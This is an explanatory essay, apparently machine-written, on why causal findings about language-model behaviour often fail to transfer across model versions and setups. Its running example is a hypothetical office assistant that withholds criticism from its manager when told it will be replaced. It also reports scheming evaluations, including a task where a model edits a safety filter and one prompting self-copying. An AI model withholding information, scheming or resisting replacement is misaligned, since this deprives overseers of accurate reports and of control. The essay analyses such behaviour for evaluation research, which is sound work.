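# Why causal models of language-model behaviour fail to transfer across versions and setups

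## What it means for a causal claim about a language model to transfer

To find out what causes a language model's behaviour, researchers put the model in a situation, change one feature of that situation, and record whether the behaviour changes. Suppose one of these experiments finds that an office assistant running on a language model withholds messages from its manager more often when the inbox contains news that the company will replace the assistant. That finding comes from one model, working under one set of instructions, inside one piece of software. It transfers if it also holds under other conditions, such as for the next model or for the same model under differently worded instructions.

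### How a model produces behaviour

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It receives a text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text until the answer is complete. Instructions, documents and everything the model has written so far are all part of this text, so a change to any of them can shift all the later probabilities. Withholding a message is the result of hundreds or thousands of these draws, so two runs on the same prompt can end differently. Experimenters therefore estimate a rate, the share of runs in which the behaviour occurs.

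Sampling settings control the draws, and the best known is temperature. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 69% and 31%, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the more likely one. Other settings determine how many answers to draw, or how much intermediate reasoning the model writes before it answers.

The probabilities come from training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides into two main stages. In pre-training, developers run enormous amounts of text and other material through the model to produce a "base model" with broad knowledge. In post-training, they shape how the model responds and acts by training it further on selected examples, or by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that pass a check, such as whether a mathematics answer is correct. A version is one release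 of the trained model. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) warns that an unannounced update between two rounds of data collection can leave researchers comparing different systems as if they were one.

People rarely use a language model on its own. An AI office assistant, for example, needs a scaffold, which is the software that fetches messages, passes them to the model and turns its output into actions. One scaffold may present the whole inbox at once and another may present it ten messages at a time, so the model works from different text even though the inbox is the same.

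A configuration is a model version together with its prompt, scaffold and sampling settings. Strictly speaking, a rate of withholding messages belongs to a configuration, so each configuration is a separate experimental subject. Many configurations may behave almost identically, but nothing in the way models work guarantees it. A thousand runs of one configuration can measure its rate precisely but cannot show whether another configuration behaves the same way. Lin makes the statistical version of this point, arguing that researchers who analyse 1,000 answers from one model as if they came from 1,000 independent people will report far too much certainty.

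### Causal claims and interventions

Researchers might test an assistant that goes through a manager's messages and passes on the important ones, including one that criticises the assistant's own work. In the control condition, the other messages are all routine. In the threat condition, one of them is instead a notice that the company will replace the assistant at the end of the month. The researchers run each condition several hundred times, keep everything else the same, and count how often the criticism fails to reach the manager. If it fails more often with the notice present, and by more than chance would explain, they have grounds for the causal claim that changing this one message, with the rest fixed, changes how often the assistant withholds criticism.

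The formal version of this idea is an intervention on a causal model, which *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) represents as a set of functions, each of which determines one variable from others. An intervention, written do(x), replaces the function that sets a variable X with a constant x and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The effect of the notice is then the difference between P(withhold | do(notice)) and P(withhold | do(no notice)). A causal graph shows the same model, with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences.

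Observation alone would be much weaker evidence. Records from real offices might show that assistants withhold more messages in companies that plan to replace them, but a company might plan the replacement because its assistant keeps losing messages. Inserting the notice by hand rules out this reverse explanation.

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes associations, interventions and counterfactuals in research into the internal workings of models. A counterfactual concerns a single case. In the office experiment, for example, would the message have got through in this particular run if the notice had been absent? A difference in average rates cannot answer that. In the paper's worked example, an experimenter alters a model's internal activity and sees it refuse more harmful requests. The experimenter can conclude that the alteration changes refusal under the conditions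 tested, but not that it will do so against new methods of attack. Similarly, the office experiment establishes its result only for the configuration tested.

Keeping "the rest" fixed is also hard, because one sentence can change several things at once. Lin recounts an experiment by Gui and Toubia in which a prompt raised the price of a product from $5 to $8. The model answered as if competitor prices and past prices were different too, and simulated demand at first rose with the price. A replacement notice might likewise imply that the company is in trouble, or that the manager is already dissatisfied. A control notice about replacing the office printer would remove some of that doubt, but not all.

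### Four things that may or may not transfer

"The result did not replicate" can mean that, in the new configuration, the behaviour occurs at a different rate, a factor's effect differs in size or direction, a factor that mattered before no longer does, or a new factor matters. The invented figures below give the share of runs in which the assistant withholds the critical message.

| Configuration (invented) | Without the notice | With the notice | Compared with the original |
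|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 25% | |
| A | 30% | 45% | Higher rates, same effect in percentage points |
| B | 10% | 12% | Same baseline, smaller effect, same direction |
| C | 10% | 4% | Opposite direction, but the notice is still a cause |
| D | 10% | 10% | The notice has dropped off the list of causes |

Three of these levels are nested. If the size of an effect carries over, so does its direction, and if the direction carries over, the factor is still a cause. The reverse does not hold, since in B the direction carries over but the size does not, and in C the notice still makes a difference but not in the same direction. The rate is separate from these three levels. Configurations B, C and D have exactly the original baseline rate (the rate when the factor is absent) but not the original's fifteen-point effect, while A has that effect with a baseline three times as high. Matching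 rates are therefore poor evidence of matching causes. One version might withhold the message in a quarter of runs because of the notice, and another might do so equally often because of an instruction to keep the manager's inbox short.

Political scientists have met the same ambiguity in repeated field experiments. Slough and Tyson show that comparing the magnitudes of two findings bears on a different concept of generalisation than comparing their signs does, and that replication can mislead researchers who overlook details of each study's design.

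An effect can reverse direction from one model to another. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, independently varied twelve features of simulated tasks, such as a threat of replacement, and measured how often models took actions that people would disapprove of. Adding material irrelevant to the task was associated with more of these actions in Anthropic's models and fewer in Meta's, while Google's models barely responded and OpenAI's gave mixed results. A claim that irrelevant material makes models misbehave would therefore hold for Anthropic's models but not transfer to Meta's.

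The weaker levels of transfer are easier to satisfy but less useful. If we know only that a replacement notice affects a new model, and not in which direction, all we can conclude is that the effect should be tested. Knowing the direction is enough to decide which safeguard to try. Forecasting how many messages will go missing also requires the size of the effect and the baseline.

### One effect, three appearances

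Whether the size of an effect has transferred depends on how one measures size. Percentage points are the obvious choice, but they behave awkwardly near 0% and 100%, where a rate has little room to move. The usual alternative is the odds ratio. The odds of a behaviour are its probability divided by the probability that it does not occur, p/(1 − p), so a rate of 50% gives odds of 1 and a rate of 90% gives odds of 9. The odds ratio divides the odds with the factor present by the odds with it absent. If the baseline rate is p and the odds ratio is R, the rate with the factor present is

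Rp / (1 − p + Rp).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the replacement notice has an odds ratio of exactly 3 in three configurations that differ only in their baselines.

| Without the notice | With the notice | Change in percentage points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 2.9% | 1.9 | 3 |
| 50% | 75% | 25 | 3 |
| 90% | about 96.4% | 6.4 | 3 |

In percentage points, the notice appears to have a very small effect in the first configuration, a large one in the second and a modest one in the third. The odds ratio is the same in all three, and only the baseline differs. Effects can also match in percentage points but differ in odds ratio. Configuration A in the earlier table kept the original's fifteen-point effect, but its odds ratio is about 1.9, compared with 3 in the original.

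Järviniemi and colleagues argue for measuring changes in probability on the odds scale. They note that a rise from 1% to 5% is a far larger relative change than a rise from 50% to 54%, though both are four percentage points. On the odds scale, the steps from 1% to 2%, 5% to 10%, 33% to 50% and 96% to 98% are roughly equal, because each is close to a doubling of the odds. The logistic model they fit to many factors at once has this assumption built in.

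It is still an assumption that threats multiply the odds of a language model withholding a message by a constant, and a model may not behave this way. Over a million office tasks, an increase from 1% to 2.9% means about 19,000 more withheld messages, while an increase from 50% to 75% means 250,000 more, even though both increases triple the odds. Percentage points are therefore better for measuring how much harm a factor does, though odds are better for testing whether two configurations respond to it in the same way.

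Low baselines also make effects harder to detect. To have the conventional 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, researchers need roughly 55 runs per condition when the baseline is 50% and roughly 800 when it is 1%. With 100 runs per condition at the 1% baseline, the control condition will contain no withheld messages more than a third of the time. A team that tests a well-behaved new version with the sample size that was enough for its badly behaved predecessor may therefore report that the notice no longer has an effect, even though its odds ratio has not changed.

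### Effect modifiers and external validity

Other differences between configurations are real. Suppose the instructions in one configuration include a line about a colleague checking the assistant's selection. In this invented example, the notice raises the withholding rate from 10% to 30% when the line is absent and leaves it at 10% when the line is present. The line is an effect modifier, a condition that changes the size or direction of another factor's effect. Whether a condition is an effect modifier depends partly on the scale, because the baseline in the previous table modifies the effect in percentage points but not the odds ratio.

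An unrecognised modifier looks like a failure to transfer. Once researchers know about it, they can use it to make a prediction. If half the tasks in the test include the checking line, the notice raises withholding by ten points on average. In an office where 90% of tasks include the line, the expected rise is two points. The calculation takes the effect measured under each condition and weights it by how common that condition is in the new setting:

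P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z),

where y is the behaviour, x the factor, z the modifier, and the asterisk marks the new setting.

Finding the modifiers is the hard part. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide from a network of researchers who run experiments on politics and governance, explains that comparing groups that happen to differ is not enough, because an unseen difference between them may be what changes the effect. The guide recommends a factorial design, in which the experimenter assigns the suspected modifier independently of the main treatment. This is easy to do with the checking line, because anyone can add or delete a sentence, but close to impossible to do with a model version from outside. Two successive versions may differ in their training data, their post-training and much else, and a researcher who finds that only the newer one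 responds to the notice cannot vary those differences one at a time.

Social scientists call this external validity. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) quotes the standard definition by Shadish, Cook and Campbell, who define it as the extent to which a causal relationship "holds over variation in persons, settings ...". It adds that even a well-randomised experiment cannot guarantee external validity, and that most concerns about it arise because effects differ from unit to unit. For language models, the persons correspond to model versions, the settings to scaffolds and surrounding text, the treatments to different wordings of the threat, and the outcomes to actions such as withholding a message or deleting a file. Lin lists prompts, tasks, model families and model versions as the dimensions to test, and concludes that researchers must often limit a causal claim to the exact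 wording they used.

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) defines external validity for a related problem, the effects of changes to how developers train models, such as adding mathematical data. The effect of a change a on an outcome y is written τ(a, y; ψ), where ψ stands for the whole training recipe. External validity then requires that τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′) for a second recipe ψ′. If ψ instead stands for a configuration and a for the replacement notice, the same equation defines transfer of an effect's size. König and colleagues also warn that an average over many model families may not describe any of them. If the notice adds fifteen points in half the models and subtracts fifteen in the other half, its average effect is zero even though it affects the outcome in every model.

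Pearl and Bareinboim complain that writers on external validity mostly list threats to it and seldom state the assumptions under which a result would transfer. They propose marking on the causal graph where two populations differ, then using the marked graph to work out whether the effect transfers. If two offices differ only in how often someone checks the assistant's work, it is enough to reweight the results from one office by the other's rate of checking. A new model version is harder to handle because the function that turns the prompt into behaviour may have changed, and reweighting old results cannot correct for that. One needs either new measurements or a reason to think that the relevant part of the function survived retraining. Most of the dispute over transfer is about whether such reasons exist.

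### Why evaluators want causal graphs

The people who assess AI risk at companies, government institutes and independent groups have to judge models before wide release, and would also like to draw conclusions about models that nobody has trained yet. They can't test every configuration. Five versions, ten wordings, three scaffolds and four sampling settings make 600 configurations, and 800 runs of each under two conditions would mean nearly a million runs for one factor and one behaviour. Tests can also differ from ordinary use in important ways, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between how systems perform in assessments and in the real world. A causal graph that held from one version to the next would let evaluators learn from an earlier model which factors drive a behaviour, check those few in its successor, and predict what happens when a customer's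 setup adds or removes one of them. Evaluators have a similar hope when they use precursor evaluations, which test for an ability that should appear before a dangerous one.

The rate of a behaviour is a poor substitute for a causal explanation of it. Järviniemi and colleagues imagine a new model that interferes with its own shutdown less often than other models do. It may have a weaker tendency towards self-preservation, or it may only be less inclined to interfere with any process that people have set up. Both explanations fit the lower rate, but they predict different behaviour when a threat to the model does not look like a shutdown. Settling such questions requires experiments that are comparable across laboratories, and these are still scarce. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices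 for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

There are three competing views of how useful a causal graph can be. The first is that effects depend so heavily on version and setup that evaluators must directly measure every configuration they care about. The second is that much of the apparent instability comes from measurement problems, namely small samples, fragile wording and unreliable scoring, and would shrink with better tests. The third is that some causes hold across models even when the rates of behaviour differ.

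## The case for measuring each model and setup directly

People who call for direct measurement mainly object to AI companies' existing practice of watching for one ability as a warning of another. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Google runs "early warning evaluations" and sets alert thresholds, which are meant to trigger if a model might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level is the safety buffer. If progress speeds up and the buffer looks too small, Google may test more often or move the thresholds.

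*Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of common practice from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives several reasons not to simply wait and test for the dangerous ability itself. A test shortly before release is early enough for the risk of misuse by amateurs, who can generally misuse a model only after its release. But a model able to act autonomously might do something unexpected inside the laboratory, a model able to deceive might undermine the tests, and thieves might steal a powerful model during training. Developers also need time to plan safeguards.

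Tests for precursor abilities have already supported a published judgement about risk. For OpenAI's 2024 *GPT-4o System Card*, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research tested for abilities that a model would need for scheming, which it defines as gaming human oversight mechanisms to pursue a goal. GPT-4o did well on written questions about other people's beliefs. When it had to act on such reasoning as an agent, using tools to complete tasks, it earned only a "weak" grade, which meant it passed at the easiest setting. Apollo concluded that GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

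Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list the assumptions behind this kind of inference. The precursor must be necessary for the dangerous ability. The test tasks must measure the precursor well. Evaluators must succeed at elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools and effort that bring out what a model can do, since a model that fails only because it lacked a suitable tool gives false reassurance. The gap between the two abilities, measured in training compute, must be wide enough for a test to fall inside it. Developers must also track everything that makes models more capable, including better data and algorithms, and forecast its effects accurately. Barnett and Thiergart accept that some orderings are likely, since a model will probably write basic programs before complicated ones with hidden back doors, but they do not think anyone can yet rigorously justify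 the assumption that the precursor is necessary.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways the warning can fail. The gap may be smaller than expected, so that the dangerous ability appears between tests. Or both abilities may appear together because a third factor produces both, and then even very frequent testing gives no warning.

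### Apollo Research's back-test

A year after the GPT-4o assessment, Apollo Research checked whether its precursor tests had predicted scheming. *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares the precursor tests Apollo designed in May 2024 with the direct tests of scheming it published that December.

The precursor tests covered self-reasoning and theory of mind, which is the ability to keep track of what someone else knows. In a typical self-reasoning task, the model has to send an email containing a particular word, but a safety filter scrambles that word. The model must notice that something is altering its output and then edit the filter's list. A theory-of-mind task might require the model to use a doctor's email to order supplies for a party where a parent will learn their baby's sex, without letting the parent find out early. The scheming tests gave a model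 a goal, let it discover that its developers or users wanted something different, and recorded whether it turned to deception or subversion.

Every task had an easy, a medium and a hard version, depending on how much help the model got. The easy version of the filter task explained the filter and named the file to edit, while the hard version gave no hint. In one scheming task, the hard version told the model to achieve its goal at all costs. The medium version also told it to ask whether its developers shared its goals, and the easy version added a suggestion that it copy itself elsewhere. Apollo ran every test 100 times on each of 22 models, using a simple scaffold with the necessary tools.

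Precursor tests are useful as an alarm if they support a claim such as "no model below 0.3 on the precursors scores above 0.1 on scheming". At each difficulty, Apollo tried every pairing of ten precursor thresholds with ten scheming thresholds and looked for misses, which were models that scored below the precursor threshold but above the scheming one. Some pairs had few misses, but the resulting claims were often almost trivial, such as one that only ruled out scheming scores above 0.85. Many of the more informative pairs missed models. Linear predictions of scheming scores from precursor scores were also poor, even though Apollo could choose with hindsight which tests to compare. Apollo judged the error rates unacceptable for high-risk decisions.

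The easy precursor tests were somewhat useful as predictors, but the hard ones were neutral or misleading. A precursor test should be easier to pass than a test of the behaviour it warns of, and the scores mostly fitted that pattern at the easy and medium levels but not at the hard level. Apollo's explanation is that its hard precursor tasks often depended on a single odd insight, such as realising that software was rewriting the model's output as the model produced it. Software rarely does this, so even very capable models often did not check for it and scored zero.

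Apollo also compared both sets of scores with a general index of model capability. The correlation was 0.816 for the precursors and 0.412 for scheming, and only the first was statistically significant. General capability therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in precursor scores but only about a sixth of the variation in scheming scores, so the precursor tests largely measured overall capability. Apollo acknowledges that its scheming tests measure both ability and propensity, which is how readily a model does something it is able to do. A test of ability was unlikely to predict the part of the scheming score that comes from propensity.

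Apollo calls this work a research note, less rigorous than a paper and based on a small set of tests with known flaws, and says that other precursor tests might do better. Its main recommendation is still to measure the ability of interest directly wherever possible, and to attempt a direct test before designing a precursor test.

The back-test is also purely correlational. Apollo compared 22 existing models and did not strengthen self-reasoning in one model while holding everything else fixed. Joshi and colleagues insist that evidence of association does not support claims about interventions, so the back-test can neither establish nor rule out that self-reasoning causes scheming. Self-reasoning may be a real cause that Apollo's hard tasks measured badly. Or general capability may raise both scores, in which case a precursor could predict scheming without causing it. Such a predictor could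 stop working once developers target it. Pearl and Bareinboim describe a similar problem in medicine: once a trial shows that a marker such as cholesterol predicts heart disease, drug companies have a reason to lower it directly, after which researchers have to reassess a drug's effect on the disease. Likewise, training a model to do badly on self-reasoning tasks might remove the warning sign without changing the scheming.

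### Why old results cannot simply be reweighted

The theoretical argument for measuring everything again is more general than one disappointing back-test, which would not be enough justification by itself. The argument covers the effects of particular causes as well as precursors, and it starts from the fact that both setup and version matter. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that, in tests before its release, GPT-5 deceived less often than OpenAI's earlier model o3, and that goals in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the model's text) significantly influenced how often GPT-5 deceived.

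When only the setup differs, researchers can often reweight the effect measured under each condition to fit the new setting. Pearl and Bareinboim call this calculation a transport formula. They illustrate it with a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older. Reweighting by age is enough if the treatment works equally well for people of the same age in both cities.

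For the office assistant, let the effect modifier z be whether the instructions state a strong goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a replacement notice raises the rate of withheld criticism by 40 percentage points when the instructions state a strong goal and by 0 when they don't. If 80% of the test cases state a strong goal, the average effect in the test is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 0 = 32 points. A customer whose instructions state one in only 20% of cases should expect 0.2 × 40 = 8 points. The formula exactly predicts this three-quarters drop in the average, which occurs without any change in the model.

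Now the developer retrains the model, and when the instructions state a goal, the notice adds only 10 points instead of 40. The customer's mix of cases has not changed, so the formula still predicts 8 points, but the true effect is 0.2 × 10 = 2. Retraining could just as easily have raised the 40 to 70, making the true effect 14 points instead of the predicted 8. The customer could not detect either error by collecting more data on how often the instructions state a goal, because the 40 in the formula comes from the old model.

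Pearl and Bareinboim's graphs use markers to show where two populations differ. The marker goes on z if the mix of cases has changed, and on the outcome if the mechanism that produces it has changed. In the simplest graph with a marked outcome, which has one cause and one outcome, the effect has to be estimated entirely from data on the new population. Retraining changes the weights that determine how a model responds to a prompt, so the graph for a new version should have a marker on the outcome unless there is a reason to omit it.

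This does not prove that retraining changes every effect. Pearl and Bareinboim describe their results as a worst-case analysis and say that further assumptions about how causes combine would permit more transfers. The new version might well have kept the 40 points, but we can't learn that from the old experiment, which is reason enough to measure the new version directly.

Reweighting can also fail without any retraining if researchers recorded the wrong condition. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, the Los Angeles study records language skills, which matter only because they correlate with age. People with the same skills may differ in age between the two cities, so they may respond differently to the treatment. The office experiment would have this problem if its researchers had sorted instructions by length as a stand-in for whether they stated a goal. Longer instructions usually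 stated one in their test, but a customer's might be mostly price lists.

### Where a precursor has worked

Precursors can predict a new ability very well under favourable conditions. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained small language models on an artificial language and tracked when each learned to continue a sequence from earlier in its text. Researchers already knew that models of this type do this using a component that looks back at the previous token, and this component forms first. In 30 training runs that differed only in their random starting point, the time at which it formed predicted almost perfectly which runs would acquire the ability sooner (a rank correlation of 0.977). The typical warning came 975 training steps ahead, about 15% of the run. Howe then fixed the forecasting rule in advance and tested it on a wider model and on a different artificial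 language. Its predicted intervals contained the true time in 10 of 10 and 9 of 10 runs, respectively.

The rule also had limits. Howe built a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for another purpose, and the precursor raised a false alarm in all ten runs where the ability could not develop. Requiring a second signal at the same time removed the false alarms. Halving either the learning rate (which sets the size of each training adjustment) or the number of examples per step made the warning period about 2.3 times as long, so the fixed figure of 975 steps no longer worked. A proportional rule, in which the alarm comes at about 84% of the time it takes the ability to develop, held up in a further blind test. In separate experiments on other tasks, alarm thresholds fitted in one domain did not work in another.

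Evaluators who favour direct measurement can accept all of this. Howe knew the mechanism, could train dozens of near-identical models, and could count false alarms by constructing runs in which the ability was impossible. He limits his claim to small models and to abilities with a known internal precursor. Scheming has no agreed mechanism, and a developer may train only one model of a given size and design. Even in Howe's experiments, a change to the training recipe upset the original calibration, and new versions of commercial models often come with such changes.

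### Targets that are too rare or too dangerous to test

A more practical objection is that some behaviours cannot be tested directly, such as helping to carry out a real biological attack. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes tests of "bottlenecks", the individual skills that experts think an attacker lacks, from simulations of a large part of an attack. Simulations are the most direct tests widely available, but even they often use substitutes for the dangerous steps because of legal and safety limits, and they cost too much to repeat for every model.

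They can also be too slow. When Anthropic (2026) revised its safety policy, it explained that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. The company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high either. It supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

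Tests can also miss rare behaviour. If a model never misbehaves in 100 runs, the number Apollo used for each test, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million runs without misbehaviour, and even then an assistant that handles ten million tasks a year might misbehave ten times a year.

These limits are real, but they also weaken the case for precursors, because nobody can check whether a precursor predicts a target that can't be measured. Apollo had to build tests for scheming itself before it could discover that its precursors were weak. When the target can't be measured, the case for a precursor has to rest on an argument that the dangerous act is impossible without that precursor, which is easier to argue for basic programming than for self-reasoning. It therefore makes sense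 to test something as close to the target as safety and money allow. Apollo also acknowledges in its own recommendation that a direct test is not always possible.

Direct tests also tend to come late, which matters most for a model that could cause harm during its own training. Developers can shorten the delay by testing intermediate versions, and Google's framework allows for checks at various points in development. But the Frontier Model Forum reports that methods for judging a finished model from an earlier snapshot are not yet reliable. Frequent testing reduces how far developers must extrapolate between versions, but they still need some early warning.

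### A direct test is also one configuration

Even evaluators who can test the behaviour itself do so in one configuration and draw conclusions about others. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) sets three conditions for drawing such conclusions. The test needs enough runs to separate a real difference from noise, its inputs must represent those in deployment, and a good result must reflect a general property of the model, not just an ability to pass that test. Testing the right version does not guarantee any of these conditions, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

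Barnett and Thiergart give an example of a direct measurement that greatly underestimated what a model could do. In one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. Other researchers then gave the same model a better scaffold, called Project Naptime, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. Barnett and Thiergart therefore hold that tests can show the least a model is capable of but not the most. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats the worst behaviour found in testing as a lower bound on the worst possible. It cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI products.

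The best reply is that testing the same version removes one source of error, even though others remain. Within a version, the function that turns text into behaviour is fixed, so the test and the customer's office differ mostly in the text that reaches the model. The transport formula therefore applies again, provided that evaluators have measured the effect under every condition that matters. That requirement is demanding. Reweighting results from the original benchmark could not have produced the 71%, because none of those runs used the new scaffold.

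Evaluators can at least state which conditions they have covered. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that regulators require every test to have stated boundaries (tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions) and evidence that connects the test to them. According to the paper, this is more feasible for a bounded workflow, such as sorting one company's messages, than for open-ended conversation, where the inputs depend on what users choose to do and how the model responds. Uses that involve several models would usually fall outside the boundaries, because most current assessments examine a single model in isolation (*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026).

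Evaluators can't measure every configuration, but they could measure the main effects again in each new model version and reweight them only across setups whose conditions the tests have covered. This can take few runs. In the invented example, suppose the assistant withholds criticism in 10% of runs without the notice. About 30 runs with the notice and 30 without, all with a stated goal, would then give an 80% chance of detecting that the old 40-point effect had fallen to 10 points. Rare behaviours require many more runs.

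## The case that much of the instability comes from measurement

Flaws in two experiments can make their results differ even when the cause under study affects both models in the same way. With too few runs, a real effect on a rare behaviour often goes undetected. Scoring rules can misclassify what a model wrote, a control condition can already contain the cause under study, and researchers can choose a scenario that looked alarming only by chance. Some researchers think such errors explain much of the instability that others attribute to the models. If they are right, many old causal claims may still hold for new models, and evaluators should improve their tests before they conclude that causal claims don't transfer.

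### Scoring that depends on the form of the answer

Earlier studies reported that rephrasing a question can change a model's accuracy, and even which of several models scores best. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) investigated how much of this variation comes from how answers are scored. They tested seven models on six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), using twelve templates (the wording around each question) per benchmark. Some templates labelled the options with letters and others with numbers, and some told the model to answer in a set phrase.

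Evaluators usually score multiple-choice questions without reading the model's answer, by comparing the probabilities it gives to the different options as the next piece of text and counting the most probable one as its choice. If the template leads the model to begin with "I have chosen", those probabilities may be a poor guide to which option it would go on to name. For free-form answers, evaluators often count matching words, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks when the reference answer is "50 years".

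Hua and colleagues replaced these methods with a judge, a second language model that was given the question, the correct answer and the response, and checked whether the response matched the correct answer. They tested Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. When scored by option probabilities, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point.

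The ranking of the models also became steadier. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means that the models rank in the same order under every template.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, usual scoring | Rank correlation, judge | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
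| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

The correlations cover four models in the first three rows and all seven for MATH. The scoring rules for MATH already recognise equivalent expressions, and they gave stable rankings without a judge, which suggests that the instability comes from crude rules rather than from rule-based scoring in general. When Hua and colleagues tested the older Llama-2, the judge reduced its standard deviation across templates from 14 points to 2, so greater robustness in recent models does not explain the stable results.

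The last column supports Hua and colleagues' argument less well. People read one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark, so automatic scoring cannot explain the differences between templates. Across all six benchmarks, only 73% of questions had the same verdict under every template. The models always took the most probable token, which rules out random sampling as the main reason for the rest. Wording therefore changes the answers to particular questions, but the changes go in both directions and mostly cancel out in the average. Hua and colleagues have good evidence that average accuracy is stable, but much weaker evidence that a model's behaviour is stable in any single case.

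A causal claim compares the rates of a behaviour in two conditions, so scoring errors in either condition can distort it. Suppose researchers count the criticism in the office experiment as withheld unless the assistant writes "FORWARD" and the message number. The true withholding rates are 10% without the replacement notice and 25% with it, but in both conditions the assistant uses other words in a fifth of the runs where it passes the message on. The researchers then record 28% and 40%, and the fifteen-point effect shrinks to twelve. The error is worse if the notice itself changes the format. If the true rate is 10% in both conditions but the assistant departs from the format only when the notice is present, the researchers record 10% and 28%, an eighteen-point effect that does not exist. In a new version that always follows the format, this effect would disappear, and the cause would seem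 to have failed to transfer.

Using a language model as the judge doesn't remove the problem entirely, because judges can be sensitive to wording too. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges the same items under two differently worded instructions, and repeated each instruction unchanged to measure how often a judge's answers changed without rewording. Rewording reduced agreement by 18 percentage points more than repetition did when the judges rated a summary's coherence from one to five, but by only about 6 points more when they decided whether a statement was correct.

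Hua and colleagues gave their judges an easier task by showing them the correct answer, and the judges' verdicts agreed closely with people's. Deciding whether an assistant has misbehaved is probably intermediate in difficulty. Järviniemi and colleagues gave their judges a description of the exact act to look for, such as suppressing one particular message, and revised it until misclassifications were rare. If a team uses the same judge and instructions throughout an experiment, much of the effect of the judge's sensitivity to wording should cancel out. Two laboratories that word their instructions differently can still get different results because of it.

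### A control condition that already contains the treatment

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a language model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Researchers first did this by including worked examples in the prompt, and Kojima and colleagues (2022) then used the single sentence "Let's think step by step". Models usually solve more reasoning problems this way, but studies disagree about which models benefit most. Early work found that it helped large models and hurt small ones, while later work found the largest benefits in models that do not reason unprompted, which are often older or smaller.

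All claims about gains from chain-of-thought depend on a comparison with direct answers. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) show in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that many models do not answer directly when asked to. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons they examined, nothing prevented the model from writing out its reasoning anyway. When a model does this, the control group receives part of the treatment.

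Ariel and colleagues tested 29 open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, in three conditions. In the chain-of-thought condition, they asked the model to reason step by step. In the "requested baseline", they asked for only the final answer. In the "forced baseline", they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut the reply off after at most 16 more tokens, which left no room to reason. A model's gain is its accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting minus its accuracy in one of the baselines.

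When asked for only the answer, the models still wrote more than 16 tokens for 43% of questions in each of two mathematics benchmarks and for 32% in a benchmark of logic and language. On GSM8K, one of the mathematics benchmarks, this share ranged from 0% to 100% across models. In a sample, a judge model detected reasoning in about two-thirds of the long mathematics answers and at most 1% of the short answers. The reasoning also improved accuracy on MATH-500, the other mathematics benchmark, where the long answers were correct 38% of the time, compared with 18% for forced answers to the same questions and 47% with chain-of-thought prompting.

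Some models reasoned far more than others without being asked, so the choice of baseline changed which models appeared to benefit. Ariel and colleagues compared every pair of models under each baseline and found that switching baselines changed which model gained more in 18% to 21% of pairs, depending on the benchmark. Changing the template but not the baseline did so in only 4% to 8% of pairs.

The most accurate model they tested was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, which they ran with its built-in reasoning switched off. Chain-of-thought prompting raised its MATH-500 score by 2.7 points over its requested answers and by 16.0 points over its forced ones. The first figure understates how much written reasoning matters to this model, because the model was already writing out its reasoning in that control condition.

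Switching off a model's reasoning mode does not reliably produce a clean control. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reasoned visibly in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended questions when its thinking mode was disabled.

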